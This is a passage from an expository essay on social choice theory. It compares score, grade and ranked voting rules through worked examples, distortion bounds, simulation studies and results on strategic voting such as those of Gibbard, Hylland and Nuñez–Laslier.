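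### Giving every voter the same range

In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended relative utilitarianism, a rule that avoids comparing voters' feelings. Each voter's favourite gets 1 and their last choice gets 0. The voter's preferences among lotteries over the candidates determine the scores in between, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Every voter has the same range of scores, much as every voter has one vote under plurality voting. The cold and warm scores already have this form, with 100 in place of 1.

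The drawback of rescaling every voter's preferences to the same range is that a voter who sees little difference between the candidates has as much influence as one whose livelihood depends on the result. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, discusses a 1995 argument by Daniel Hausman that this rescaling is the only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, and that it is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the unfairness with diets. It isn't obvious that we should treat a modest person eating cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar as equally well off. Weintraub argues that Hausman fails to show that rescaling is the only method.

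The charge of unfairness is strong if the rescaled numbers are meant to measure well-being. It is weaker if they are shares of voting power, because most supporters of democracy want voters to have equal shares.

Rescaling also weakens the claim that score voting escapes Arrow's theorem. The claim rests on the fact that a candidate's total depends only on the scores for that candidate, so the order of L and M in the result depends only on their scores. But this protects voters from spoilers only if they would give L and M the same scores whoever else was running. Suppose R withdraws from the election with the cold scores, and voters rescale.

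| Voters | Scores with R running (L, M, R) | Scores after R withdraws (L, M) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100, 10, 0 | 100, 0 |
| 35 | 0, 10, 100 | 0, 100 |
| 25 | 40, 100, 0 | 0, 100 |
| Average | 50, 32.5, 35 | 40, 60 |

With R out of the race and the voters using new scores, M leads L by 60 to 40, whereas L had led M by 50 to 32.5. Nobody has changed their mind about L or M, so R was a spoiler, as a third candidate can be in a plurality election. If the voters had kept their old scores, L would still be ahead, but R's 35 supporters would be using only a tenth of the scale in a two-candidate race.

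Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition compares different ballots for the same list of candidates, but rescaling has the same effect there. If R stays in the race but those 35 voters come to think R is no better than L, rescaling raises their score for M from 10 to 100, and M passes L by 64 to 50.

Dhillon and Mertens accept this dependence and replace Arrow's condition with a weaker one. Removing a candidate must leave the order of the others unchanged only if every voter considers that candidate exactly as good as the same lottery over the others. Such a candidate can't be anyone's sole favourite or sole last choice, so the removal doesn't stretch anyone's scale. The weaker condition doesn't cover the removal of R, who is the favourite of 35 voters.

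### Grades as a shared language

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki avoid utilities. In their method, majority judgment, voters give each candidate a grade such as "excellent", "good" or "poor". A candidate's overall grade is the median, the middle one when the voters' grades are listed in order. If five voters give a candidate A, B, B, E and E, the overall grade is B. Balinski and Laraki defend the median by arguing that an absolute majority would consider any other grade too high or too low. The median also requires only that voters agree on the order of the grades, so "good" needn't be any particular distance above "fair".

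The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with an odd number of voters, ranking candidates by their median grades meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. However, a candidate can lose to a rival whom nearly everyone likes less. Suppose 50 voters grade Alice "excellent" and Bob "good", 50 grade Alice "fair" and Bob "poor", and one grades Alice "fair" and Bob "good". Bob's median is "good" and Alice's is "fair", so Bob wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer Alice. A defender of majority judgment can reply that 51 voters graded Bob "good" and 51 graded Alice only "fair", but this defence assumes that the grades mean the same thing to every voter.

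Balinski and Laraki insist that voters share a "common language" of grades, but don't define it precisely. Michael Morreau proved in 2016 that if voters may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, a set of grades contains no more information than the corresponding rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. The dispute over comparing voters' utilities thus becomes a dispute over comparing their grades. The dispute over grades is arguably easier to settle, because people learn what "good" means from each other, and experiments can test how consistently voters use a scale.

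Arrow came to look favourably on grading. In The Center for Election Science's *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, recorded in October 2012, he described a ballot on which voters sort candidates into classes such as "good" and "very bad", and said that his theorem didn't cover it. *Nobelist Ken Arrow now endorses Score Voting*, a page on a site that campaigns for score voting, presents his remarks as an endorsement, but they were more hesitant. He was "a little inclined to think" that a system with three or four classes was "probably the best", despite his concerns about manipulation, and he considered approval voting too coarse. His reason was that scoring collects more information, which is a much weaker claim than that voters' utilities can be added together.

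### Whether a strongly affected minority should prevail

Even if we could compare strength of preference perfectly, we would still have to decide whether it should count. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority cares far more about the outcome than the majority does.

With the cold scores, the choice between L and M is a case of this kind. A majority prefers M, by 60 to 40. But L's 40 supporters would each lose 90 points if M won, a total of 3,600, while 35 of M's supporters would gain 10 points each and the other 25 would gain 60 each, a total of 1,850. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proved in 2010 that weighting each vote by what the voter has at stake gives the highest total utility, and that equal votes are sure to do so only when the stakes are equal. For someone who wants the greatest total benefit and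 trusts these numbers, L should win.

The best-known formal argument for equal votes is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. He showed that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds to every change of vote in the right direction. But his framework records only which option each voter prefers, not how strongly. Score voting also treats voters alike, since the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. The theorem therefore can't show that voters should have no way to express how strong their preferences are.

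The case for counting only how each voter ranks the candidates has to be a moral one. On one view, a vote is a share of authority over common affairs, and caring more about the result doesn't entitle anyone to a larger share. Strength of feeling can also be a poor guide to how much a voter has at stake. A zealot may be furious about a neighbour's conduct that does him no harm, and someone who has long been poor may have learned to expect little and so report only mild preferences. Constitutional rights may protect minorities better than extra voting weight would, since rights don't depend on how strongly people feel on election day.

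Supporters of counting intensity can answer that rights cover only a few subjects. Most of what governments do, such as closing a hospital or rerouting a road, can seriously harm a few people to make life slightly easier for many. Equal counting isn't neutral in such cases, because it treats a faint preference and a desperate one as equally important. Intensity already affects elections to some extent through turnout, since people who hardly care often stay at home.

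Dahl doubted that constitutional rules could solve the problem. Equal representation of the states in the US Senate, for example, gives extra power to people in small states whether or not they feel strongly. A rated ballot addresses strength of preference directly, but it relies on voters to admit when their preferences are mild. L wins with the cold scores only because R's 35 supporters, who belong to the majority that prefers M to L, give M just 10 points. If they gave M 61 or more, M would win.

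## How much worse the winner can be when only rankings are counted

With the warm scores, IRV elects L although M's average is 1.7 times L's. With the cold scores, the Borda count elects M although L's average is 1.54 times M's. Since 2006, computer scientists have worked out how large that ratio can get under different voting rules. They assume that voters rank honestly and that it makes sense to add up different voters' utilities. Many economists reject the second assumption.

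### The worst case with two candidates

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein called the largest possible ratio a rule's distortion. In the definition that Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) give in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, each voter has a numerical utility for every candidate but reports only the order, and the rule picks a winner from those rankings. Then:

distortion = the largest possible value of (total utility of the best candidate ÷ total utility of the winner)

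Distortion is the worst case over every set of rankings and every set of utilities consistent with them. It is as if an opponent saw the rankings and the winner, then chose the utilities that make the winner look worst while still fitting the rankings. A rule that always elected the best candidate would have a distortion of 1.

Suppose 51 voters slightly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B.

| Voters | Utility of A | Utility of B |
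|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 26.01 | 73.99 |

A wins by 51 votes to 49, but B's ratings total 73.99 and A's total 26.01, a ratio of 2.84. If the 51 voters become almost indifferent, rating each candidate about 0.5, the ratio rises to 2.92. It approaches 3 as the majority also shrinks towards half.

Electing B wouldn't be safer, because the rankings would be the same if the 51 cared a great deal and the 49 hardly at all. A's total would then be 75.5 and B's 24.5, a ratio of 3.08. Majority rule is the safest way to name a winner from two-candidate rankings, and its worst-case ratio falls as the majority grows. If a share p of the voters prefer the winner, the ratio can't exceed (2 − p)/p, which is 2.33 for a 60 percent majority and 2 for a two-thirds majority.

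These figures are possible only if nearly everyone on the winning side is indifferent and nearly everyone on the losing side is passionate. A local vote on closing one village's school might come close to these conditions, but an election with strong feelings on both sides would not.

### More candidates

If utilities can be any size, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose 99 voters value A at 1 and B at 0, while one voter values B at a million and A at 0. A wins by 99 to 1, but B's total utility is about 10,000 times A's. Researchers therefore usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to one. Like the rescaling in relative utilitarianism, this stops a single voter from dominating the total.

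Even then, the worst case grows quickly with the number of candidates, m. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) gives a short argument for this. Suppose that, in an election with ten candidates and 90 voters, nine of the candidates are each the first choice of ten voters, and all 90 voters rank the tenth candidate, O, second.

- If a rule elects O, the voters might value only their favourites. O's total would be 0 and the ratio infinite.
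- If it elects one of the other nine, say A, then A's ten supporters might value all ten candidates equally, at 0.1 each. The other 80 voters might split their utility evenly between their favourite and O. A's total would be 1 and O's would be 41.

A rule that names a winner without drawing lots must take one of these two options, so its distortion is at least 41 with ten candidates. With m candidates, this lower bound is about m²/2.

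Plurality voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. With m candidates, its winner has at least 1/m of the first preferences, and each of those voters gives their favourite a utility of at least 1/m. With n voters, the winner's total is at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so the best candidate's total is at most m² times the winner's, or 100 times with ten candidates.

The Borda count does far worse by this measure, because its distortion has no upper limit even when each voter's utilities add up to one. In the example it elects O, who gets 8 points from each voter and 720 in total, while the other nine candidates average 370. O may be a compromise that every voter likes, but the rankings are also consistent with O being worthless to all of them.

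Plurality ignores everything below first place, yet its distortion is within a constant factor of the best any ranked rule could achieve. This is because distortion very heavily penalizes electing a candidate who might have no value to any voter, and a first preference is the only part of a ranking that proves a voter assigns a candidate some utility. Someone who thinks second choices usually have some value will give less weight to this result.

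### Drawing lots

Officials can reduce the worst case by choosing the winner at random, with odds that depend on the rankings. Distortion then compares the best candidate's total utility with the winner's average total over all possible draws. Randomness helps because the imagined opponent has to choose the utilities before the draw, without knowing who will win.

The improvement has a limit too. Kahng, Latifian and Shah use a construction like this in *Voting with Intensive Preferences*. There are 100 candidates and 1,000 voters, and ten of the candidates are each the first choice of 100 voters. Any lottery gives at least one of those ten at most a 10 percent chance. Suppose that candidate's 100 supporters value nobody else, while the other 900 voters are indifferent among all 100 candidates. The candidate's total is then 109 and everyone else's is 9. The lottery's average is at most 19,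 so the ratio is at least 5.7. In general, the ratio grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of candidates.

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found the first rule that matches that order. Half the time, the rule picks any candidate at random. The other half, it draws a committee of about √m candidates and picks one member at random. It draws the committee so that, on average, only a small share of voters prefer any given candidate to everyone on the committee. A large group with strong feelings is therefore likely to have someone it likes on the committee.

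This may suit a group dividing a budget, since the odds can serve as shares of the money. Few people would accept it for choosing a governor, and the average is a poor guide to how bad a single draw might be.

### Voters and candidates as points

Utilities that add up to one can still follow implausible patterns. Political scientists often picture voters and candidates as points in a space of political opinion, with each voter preferring the nearer candidates. *Approximating Optimal Social Choice Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) uses this model to measure distortion. It treats a candidate as worse for a voter the farther apart they are, and defines distortion as the winner's total distance from all voters divided by the lowest such total for any candidate. The analysis doesn't require knowing where the points are. It assumes only that distances obey the triangle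 inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

That assumption guarantees a ratio of at most 3 for a two-candidate majority winner. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, prove this along the following lines. Suppose A and B are a distance D apart and at least half of the n voters prefer A.

1. Anyone who prefers A is at least D/2 from B, so B's total cost is at least n/2 × D/2 = nD/4.
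2. Electing A instead of B adds at most D to the cost of each voter who prefers B. There are at most n/2 of them, so the extra cost is at most nD/2.
3. The extra cost is therefore at most twice B's total, and A's total is at most three times B's.

The example with 51 and 49 voters nearly reaches this limit. Suppose A is at 0 and B is at 10 on a line, with 51 voters just on A's side of the midpoint and 49 at B's position. The voters' distances to A add up to about 745 and their distances to B to about 255, a ratio of 2.92.

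The same argument applies to a Condorcet winner, but some elections don't have one and some rules don't elect it. In *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences*, Skowron and Elkind describe elections on a line in which familiar rules do badly. Two similar examples show why.

- Plurality: nine candidates stand at +1, each with ten supporters at the same spot. A tenth candidate stands at −1 and gets the votes of 11 people who are just left of 0. The tenth candidate wins with 11 votes, at a total cost of about 191. Any of the other nine would have cost about 11.
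- Borda count: one candidate stands at +1 with 89 voters at the same spot. Nine similar candidates stand at −1, and ten voters just left of 0 prefer all nine to the one at +1. If everyone ranks the nine in the same order, the first of them wins by 802 points to 801, at a cost of about 188 against 10.

The first is an extreme case of vote splitting. IRV corrects it by passing each eliminated candidate's votes to another candidate at +1. The second resembles the case in which two weaker copies of R enter the race. The table gives the worst possible ratios for several rules.

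| Rule | Worst ratio with m candidates | With 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | 19 |
| Borda count | 2m − 1 | 19 |
| IRV | grows at a rate between √(log m) and log m | no exact figure |
| Copeland's rule | 5 | 5 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | 3 |
| Best known lottery | 2.1248 | 2.1248 |

Copeland's rule elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. Plurality Veto, which Fatih Kizilkaya and David Kempe devised in 2022, gives each candidate one point for every voter who ranks them first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate who still has any, and the last candidate with points wins. Plurality Veto has a figure of 3, and no rule that names a winner without drawing lots can do better.

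Among the 100 voters who rank L, M and R, the winner under Plurality Veto depends on the order of the turns. M wins if L's supporters go first, then M's, then R's. L wins if that order is reversed. Both winners are within the limit of 3, so the limit doesn't settle the dispute between L's defenders and M's.

IRV does much better than plurality and the Borda count in this model. *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) shows that IRV's distortion stays below a constant when all the points lie on a line, and grows extremely slowly in spaces with few dimensions. The bad cases for plurality and the Borda count can occur even on a line. If a few issues explain most political disagreement, as many political scientists believe, IRV's worst case is better than the table suggests.

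*Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (Pierczynski and Skowron, 2019) uses a different standard, comparing how many voters find the winner acceptable with how many find the most widely accepted candidate acceptable. By that measure, IRV's worst case is worse than plurality's. Suppose W has 26 first preferences, X has 25 and Y has 49. X's supporters rank W second, and everyone else ranks X second. IRV eliminates X and elects W by 51 to 49. Yet all 100 voters might find X acceptable, while only W's 26 supporters find W acceptable.

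Approval ballots do not fix distortion if voters can set their thresholds anywhere. Suppose 99 voters stand exactly where B is and approve of both candidates, while one voter stands where A is and approves only of A. A wins by 100 approvals to 99, and the total distance between the voters and the winner is 99 times what it would have been with B. Anshelevich and colleagues report that the distortion of approval voting has no upper limit. This fits FairVote's complaint about voters setting their own thresholds, although it would be strange for all 99 voters at B's position to approve of A as well.

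Choosing the winner by lottery can bring the limit below 3. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice gives 3 − 2/n with n voters, which is barely below 3 in a large electorate. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, reached 2.1248 with a more complex lottery, and no lottery can do better than about 2.1126. Such a lottery may give some chance to many candidates, including ones that most voters dislike. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, showed that a lottery between two well-chosen candidates can always do better than 3, though their proof guarantees only a tiny improvement. When half the voters share a first choice, a two-candidate lottery can guarantee 7/3.

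All these ratios depend on where the scale starts. Suppose every voter in the example with A at 0 and B at 10 is also disappointed with politics in general, which adds 5 to their cost for both candidates. The totals become 1,245 for A and 755 for B, so the ratio drops from 2.92 to 1.65, although the difference is still 490. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries leave the zero point arbitrary, so a ratio of totals requires a separate assumption about where zero lies.

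### What a little information about intensity adds

Officials could collect some information about intensity without asking voters for a full set of scores. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) worked out in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* how much a few numerical questions help. In their simplest method, voters rank all the candidates and report their utilities for their first λ choices, and the candidate with the highest total of reported utilities wins. With m candidates, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ. For ten candidates, this limit is 10 if each voter answers one question and 4 if each answers three, whereas the distortion of any rule that uses only rankings and doesn't draw lots can reach 41.

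A method based on repeated halving does better. It finds how far down a voter's ranking the candidates remain at least half as good as the favourite, then at least a quarter as good, and so on. With a number of questions per voter proportional to (log m)², where m is the number of candidates, the distortion stays below a constant however many candidates run. This is useful for a committee choosing among thousands of options. For ten candidates, (log₂ 10)² is already about 11, so officials might as well ask each voter for all ten utilities.

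The limits still hold, with a larger constant, if each answer is only accurate to within a fixed factor. They also hold without assuming that each voter's utilities add up to one, but the answers then need a common unit across voters, which ordinalists say does not exist.

The case for collecting preference intensity depends heavily on how accurate the answers are. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues study rules that receive the rankings along with an unreliable estimate of everyone's utilities. Any such rule whose distortion is bounded when the estimate is wrong can have distortion as high as m − 1 even when the estimate is right. A rule with distortion of order m when the estimate is right must have distortion of order m³ when it is wrong, which is worse than ignoring the estimate and using plurality.

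Marking strong preferences requires less of voters than rating every candidate. Kahng and colleagues let voters write B ≫ A if they value A at no more than a set fraction of B's value. Suppose the fraction is one half, 51 voters write A ≻ B, and 49 write B ≫ A. If voters must mark every strong preference, the 51 who wrote A ≻ B must value B at more than half as much as A. Electing B then gives a ratio of at most 1.01, while electing A could give 2.92. If marking is optional, electing B could give a ratio of 2.06, which is still below the 2.92 possible with A.

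The marks help a great deal in elections like this one, but not in every election. When marking is optional, the worst-case limits don't improve, because every voter might leave the marks out. Kahng and colleagues show that when marking is compulsory, lotteries still can't do better than order √m, and rules without lotteries can't do better than about m^1.25. They leave open whether rules without lotteries could improve on m².

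A newer paper, *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, finds the same contrast in the model with distances. With optional marks, the best possible figure is still 3. For compulsory marks, the paper gives a formula for the lowest figure that any rule without lotteries could achieve. If a strong preference means that the voter is no more than half as far from the preferred candidate as from the other, the formula gives 2 for two candidates and 2.88 for ten. Compulsory marks could therefore lower the figure a lot in a two-candidate race but hardly at all in a crowded one. However, rules can do much better than the worst case if most voters have a strong preference near the top of their rankings, as many people probably do.

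### The average case

Worst-case analysis assumes the utilities that make the winner as bad as possible. Suppose instead that every voter's utility for every candidate is an independent random number, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. With m candidates, a voter's utilities divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 1/(m + 1). The candidate ranked k-th has m + 1 − k gaps below them, so their utility averages (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1). With three candidates, the first choice has an average utility of 3/4, the second 1/2 and the third 1/4.

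Under these assumptions, a ranked rule maximizes expected total utility if it replaces each place on a ballot with that place's average utility, adds these up for each candidate and elects the one with the highest total. Each place is worth 1/(m + 1) more than the one below it, so the places are equally spaced, as in the Borda count. For the 100 voters, the expected totals are 56.25 for M, 51.25 for L and 42.5 for R, in the same order as their Borda scores.

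The assumptions also imply that rankings lose very little. M's expected lead over L is 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so L would have the higher total in only about one in 200 such elections. With 10,000 voters in the same proportions, the expected lead is 500 and the standard deviation only about 19. Some voters prefer M to L slightly and others strongly, but these differences cancel out in a large electorate.

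They cancel only because each voter's utilities are independent of everyone else's. In the cold scores, 75 voters all have a low opinion of M. This could easily happen in a real election, since voters watch the same debates and read about the same scandals. If M is dull but harmless, most L and R supporters might feel lukewarm about M, and a larger electorate wouldn't make the error any smaller. Rankings lose the most when strength of preference is correlated with which side a voter is on.

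Equal spacing between the scores also depends on the uniform distribution. Suppose that voters find most candidates mediocre and a few very good, so that utilities follow an exponential distribution. With three candidates, the average gap between first and second place is then twice the gap between second and third, so the best scores are 3, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0. M still beats L, but only by 150 to 145.

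Other ways of relaxing the worst case also favour the Borda count. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017), in *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates*, assume that the candidates are a random sample of the voters. The Borda count's average distortion then stays below a constant however many candidates run, while plurality's does not. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) assumes that voters' rankings are partly random instead of strictly following distance. The Borda count's worst case again becomes much less severe, because irrelevant candidates inflate a bad candidate's score less. Neither assumption covers the deliberate nomination of copies, which is what makes the Borda count do badly on a line.

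### Simulated elections

Researchers have also tested rules on large numbers of computer-generated elections. The usual measure compares the winner with a candidate picked at random:

efficiency = (winner's utility − average candidate's utility) ÷ (best candidate's utility − average candidate's utility)

A rule that always elects the best candidate scores 100 percent, and a random choice scores 0 on average. With the warm scores, M would score 100 percent and L −24 percent. With the cold scores, L would score 100 percent and M −62 percent. Simulators calculate the average over thousands of elections, so the result depends on how often each kind occurs.

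The mathematician Samuel Merrill published an influential study of this kind in 1984. He simulated some electorates with independent random utilities and others in which voters and candidates had positions in a space of issues. He assumed that voters were honest and, under approval voting, approved of every candidate they considered better than average. With random utilities, the Borda count and approval voting had high efficiency. Plurality did worst, and its efficiency fell as more candidates ran. The Borda count's success there was predictable because its points match the average utility at each rank.

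Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting, reported a larger set of simulations in 2000. Smith measured "Bayesian regret", the average utility that voters lose when the best candidate doesn't win, and varied the number of candidates, the voters' knowledge and the share of tactical voters. Score voting had the lowest regret of the common rules. With honest voters, this result nearly follows from the simulation's assumptions, because voters' scores are their rescaled utilities and regret is measured in total utility. The results with tactical voters are more informative, but they depend on the tactics that Smith programmed.

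Jameson Quinn, then on the board of the Center for Election Science, published simulations of "voter satisfaction efficiency" in 2017. Quinn grouped the simulated voters into clusters with similar opinions on many issues, which is more realistic than assuming independent preferences. With honest voters, IRV did better than plurality, and both score voting and ranked rules that elect the Condorcet winner did better than IRV. The Condorcet rules' performance weakens the case for rated ballots, since it suggests that much of IRV's loss comes from how it counts rankings rather than from what rankings leave out.

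Smith and Quinn both had ties to groups that favour rated ballots. Those ties are a reason to look closely at their modelling choices, such as how clusters form and how voters turn opinions into scores, though they don't make the calculations wrong. Merrill's and Smith's random electorates have no parties, campaigns or shared news.

Neither kind of research measures how often ranked ballots elect the wrong candidate in practice. Plurality's distortion of 19 means that an election that bad is possible, but doesn't give its probability. A simulated efficiency is an average for an electorate that someone designed, and a different design could reverse the order of the better rules. The real union ballots that Levin and Nalebuff recounted contained only rankings, so they can't show whether the candidate who won under most rules also had the highest total utility. To find out, researchers would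 need to know how strongly voters in real elections felt, but voters have a reason to exaggerate when they know their answers will affect the result.

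## Whether voters would report strength of preference truthfully

R's 35 supporters put L last, but their honest low scores for M help L win. If they exaggerated their liking for M enough to elect M, each of them would gain 10 points and each of L's 40 supporters would lose 90. Anyone who wants to count strength of preference has to deal with this incentive to exaggerate.

### What Gibbard and Hylland proved

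Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, considered any procedure in which each participant chooses an action, such as filling in a ballot, and the actions alone determine the outcome, without chance. The ballots can contain rankings, approvals, scores or anything else. Suppose at least three outcomes are possible and every participant, whatever their preferences, has an action that is best no matter what the others do. Gibbard proved that one participant must then be a dictator, able to secure any of the outcomes alone. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the version for ranked ballots.

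Approval voting is no exception. An L supporter with the warm scores should mark only L if the contest is between L and M, but both L and M if it is between M and R, so no single ballot is best in both situations.

The theorem doesn't show how often a tactical ballot would get a voter a better result, and a voter needs some idea of how others will vote to find such a ballot. It also doesn't apply to elections with two candidates, where voting for the one you prefer is always best.

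Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that a rule of this kind can't use strength of preference if honesty is always to be a voter's best choice. Suppose a voter prefers L to M, and two sets of scores rank the candidates the same way, but one elects L and the other elects M. If the voter's true scores elect M, the voter would do better to submit the other set. So the winner can depend only on the order of the voter's preferences.

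Letting a rule pick the winner by lottery makes little difference. The economist Aanund Hylland showed this in an unpublished 1980 paper, and *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. The proof assumes at least three candidates, a single favourite for each voter, and voters who judge lotteries by expected utility. If honesty is always best for each voter, and a candidate who is everyone's favourite is certain to win, the rule must be a random dictatorship, even if it can use full numerical utilities. In a random dictatorship, each voter has a fixed probability of being the one whose favourite wins.

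If all 100 voters are equally likely to be chosen, L wins with probability 40 percent, R with 35 percent and M with 25 percent, whether the scores are warm or cold. Dutta and his co-authors illustrate the drawback with 1,000 voters who have different favourites but share the same second choice, which a random dictatorship can never elect. They also found that other truthful rules exist if voters can't have preferences smaller than some minimum size, but those rules approach random dictatorship as the minimum shrinks.

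In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) asks which voters would be honest under a given rule, rather than requiring honesty to be best for all of them. One of the rules elects any candidate whom a majority ranks first, and otherwise draws the winner at random, with equal chances, from the candidates whom at least one voter ranks first. With three candidates, honesty is best under this rule for anyone who prefers their first choice to their second at least as strongly as their second to their third.

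All 100 voters meet that condition with the cold scores, but L's supporters don't with the warm scores. For them, a random draw among all three candidates is then worth an average of 60 and M is worth 80, so an L supporter whose ballot could give M a majority should rank M first. With the cold scores, the draw is worth about 37 and M only 10. Truthful rules can therefore rely less on chance when voters strongly prefer their favourites, but a compromise is most useful when voters have an acceptable second choice.

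### Exaggeration in a large score election

One ballot matters in a large election only if two candidates are almost tied. Take the L supporter with the warm scores, who has given L 100 and R 0 and is deciding what to give M. An extra point for M might help M beat R, which would be worth 80 to her, or help M beat L, which would cost her 20. The point is therefore worth

80 × (chance that it decides between M and R) − 20 × (chance that it decides between M and L)

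This value is practically the same for the hundredth point as for the first, because one ballot barely affects the chances of a tie, so if one point is worth giving, all 100 are. Her honest score of 80 is therefore never better than both the top and bottom scores. She should give M the top score if a tie with L is less than four times as likely as a tie with R, and the bottom score if it is more than four times as likely.

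Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, prove a general version of this for rules that add up points. A ballot of 100, 80 and 0 is equivalent to a mixture of 80 percent of a ballot with 100, 100 and 0 and 20 percent of one with 100, 0 and 0. Its value to a tactical voter lies between theirs, so one of the two is at least as good. Apart from ballots that amount to abstaining, the only score ballots that aren't mixtures of others are approval ballots, which give every candidate either the top or the bottom score. They also show that two rules with the same unmixed ballots are strategically equivalent in large elections, so score voting becomes approval voting when voters are tactical.

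If voters expect M and L to be the front-runners, each voter gives 100 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other. R's supporters also give R 100, since doing so doesn't weaken their vote between M and L.

| Voters | Honest warm scores (L, M, R) | Honest cold scores (L, M, R) | Tactical scores in both cases (L, M, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100, 80, 0 | 100, 10, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 35 | 0, 80, 100 | 0, 10, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
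| 25 | 40, 100, 0 | 40, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| Average | 50, 85, 35 | 50, 32.5, 35 | 40, 60, 35 |

M gets 60 and L gets 40, exactly their head-to-head vote. The totals are the same for warm and cold voters, so they no longer reflect intensity. A supporter of Condorcet's approach would be pleased with the winner, but the scores provide no more information than a ranking would.

Tactical scores can still carry some information about strength of preference if the middle candidate isn't a front-runner. Suppose voters expect L and R to lead, and think M equally likely to tie with either. M's supporters then raise L's score to keep R out. The supporters of L and R give M 100 if M is above the midpoint of their own scale and 0 if not. The warm scores produce averages of 100 for M, 65 for L and 35 for R, and the cold scores produce 65 for L, 35 for R and 25 for M. The candidate with the highest total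 utility wins in both cases, although no one has scored honestly. So the result of a tactical score election depends a good deal on which candidates the polls show as front-runners.

Nuñez and Laslier's equivalence doesn't hold for small electorates. According to an earlier working paper, *Overstating*, voters in small groups need not exaggerate, but offering them more grades makes little difference to who can win.

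Advocates of score voting can also reply that many people will score honestly, and experiments have measured how far real scores depart from tactical ones. But when some voters are honest and others are tactical, the tactical ones have more influence. In the example with the warm scores, if only L's supporters exaggerate, giving M 0 instead of 80, M's lead over L falls from 35 points to 3.

### How tactical ranking can bring intensity back

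Lehtinen, who defends comparing voters' utilities, argues that tactical voting lets strength of preference affect the result under ranked rules. A voter who slightly prefers one candidate to another loses little by reversing them on the ballot, so voters with weak preferences are more willing to compromise. In Lehtinen's computer simulations, voters with imperfect information who maximised their own expected utility elected candidates with higher total utility, on average, than honest voters did.

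Under plurality voting, L wins with both the warm and the cold scores if everyone votes honestly. Suppose R's supporters come to think that M is three times as likely as R to end up in a tie with L. With the warm scores, electing M rather than L is worth 80 to them and electing R rather than L is worth 100, so voting for M has the higher expected value. They switch, and M wins by 60 to 40. With the cold scores, electing M is worth only 10 to them, so they stay with R and L wins. Plurality ballots don't record strength of preference, yet the candidate with the highest total utility wins in both cases.

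The Borda count works similarly. If everyone votes honestly, M wins with 125 points to 105 for L and 70 for R. L's 40 supporters can lower M's total by ranking M last, but this raises R's total and could elect R. With the cold scores, they would gain 90 if L replaced M and lose only 10 if R did, so many might take the risk. Few would take it with the warm scores, because they would gain 20 or lose 80. If between 21 and 34 of them do it, L wins. If 36 or more do it, R wins, which is their worst result.

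The Borda example also shows how much the argument depends on numbers that voters can't easily know. In the plurality example, R's supporters had to believe that M was a stronger challenger than R, although honest polls of first preferences would show M in last place. If they believed those polls, they would stay with R despite the warm scores, and L would win. Lehtinen's case is strongest when voters have decent information and their readiness to compromise reflects how they feel about the candidates rather than how much attention they pay to tactics.

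Tactical voting distorts the record of voters' preferences even when it produces a better winner. In the plurality example, 35 of M's 60 votes come from people who prefer R, and R's official total is zero.

### Kim's comparison of ranked and rated rules

Gibbard and Hylland required honesty to be best whatever other people do. A weaker requirement is that honesty should be best on average for each voter, provided that everyone else is honest. Economists call this Bayesian incentive compatibility. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2017, uses this standard and assumes that:

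- there are at least three candidates and at least five voters;
- each voter's utilities are private and independent of other voters' utilities, with the same probability distribution for every voter;
- no candidate is special in advance, so that every ranking is equally likely and strength of preference follows the same pattern whichever candidates are involved;
- no money changes hands.

Under these assumptions, Kim proves that a rule can use strength of preference, make honest reporting the voters' best strategy, and give higher expected total utility than any rule that uses only rankings. The best ranked rules can also be made truthful, so truthfulness doesn't distinguish the two kinds of rule here.

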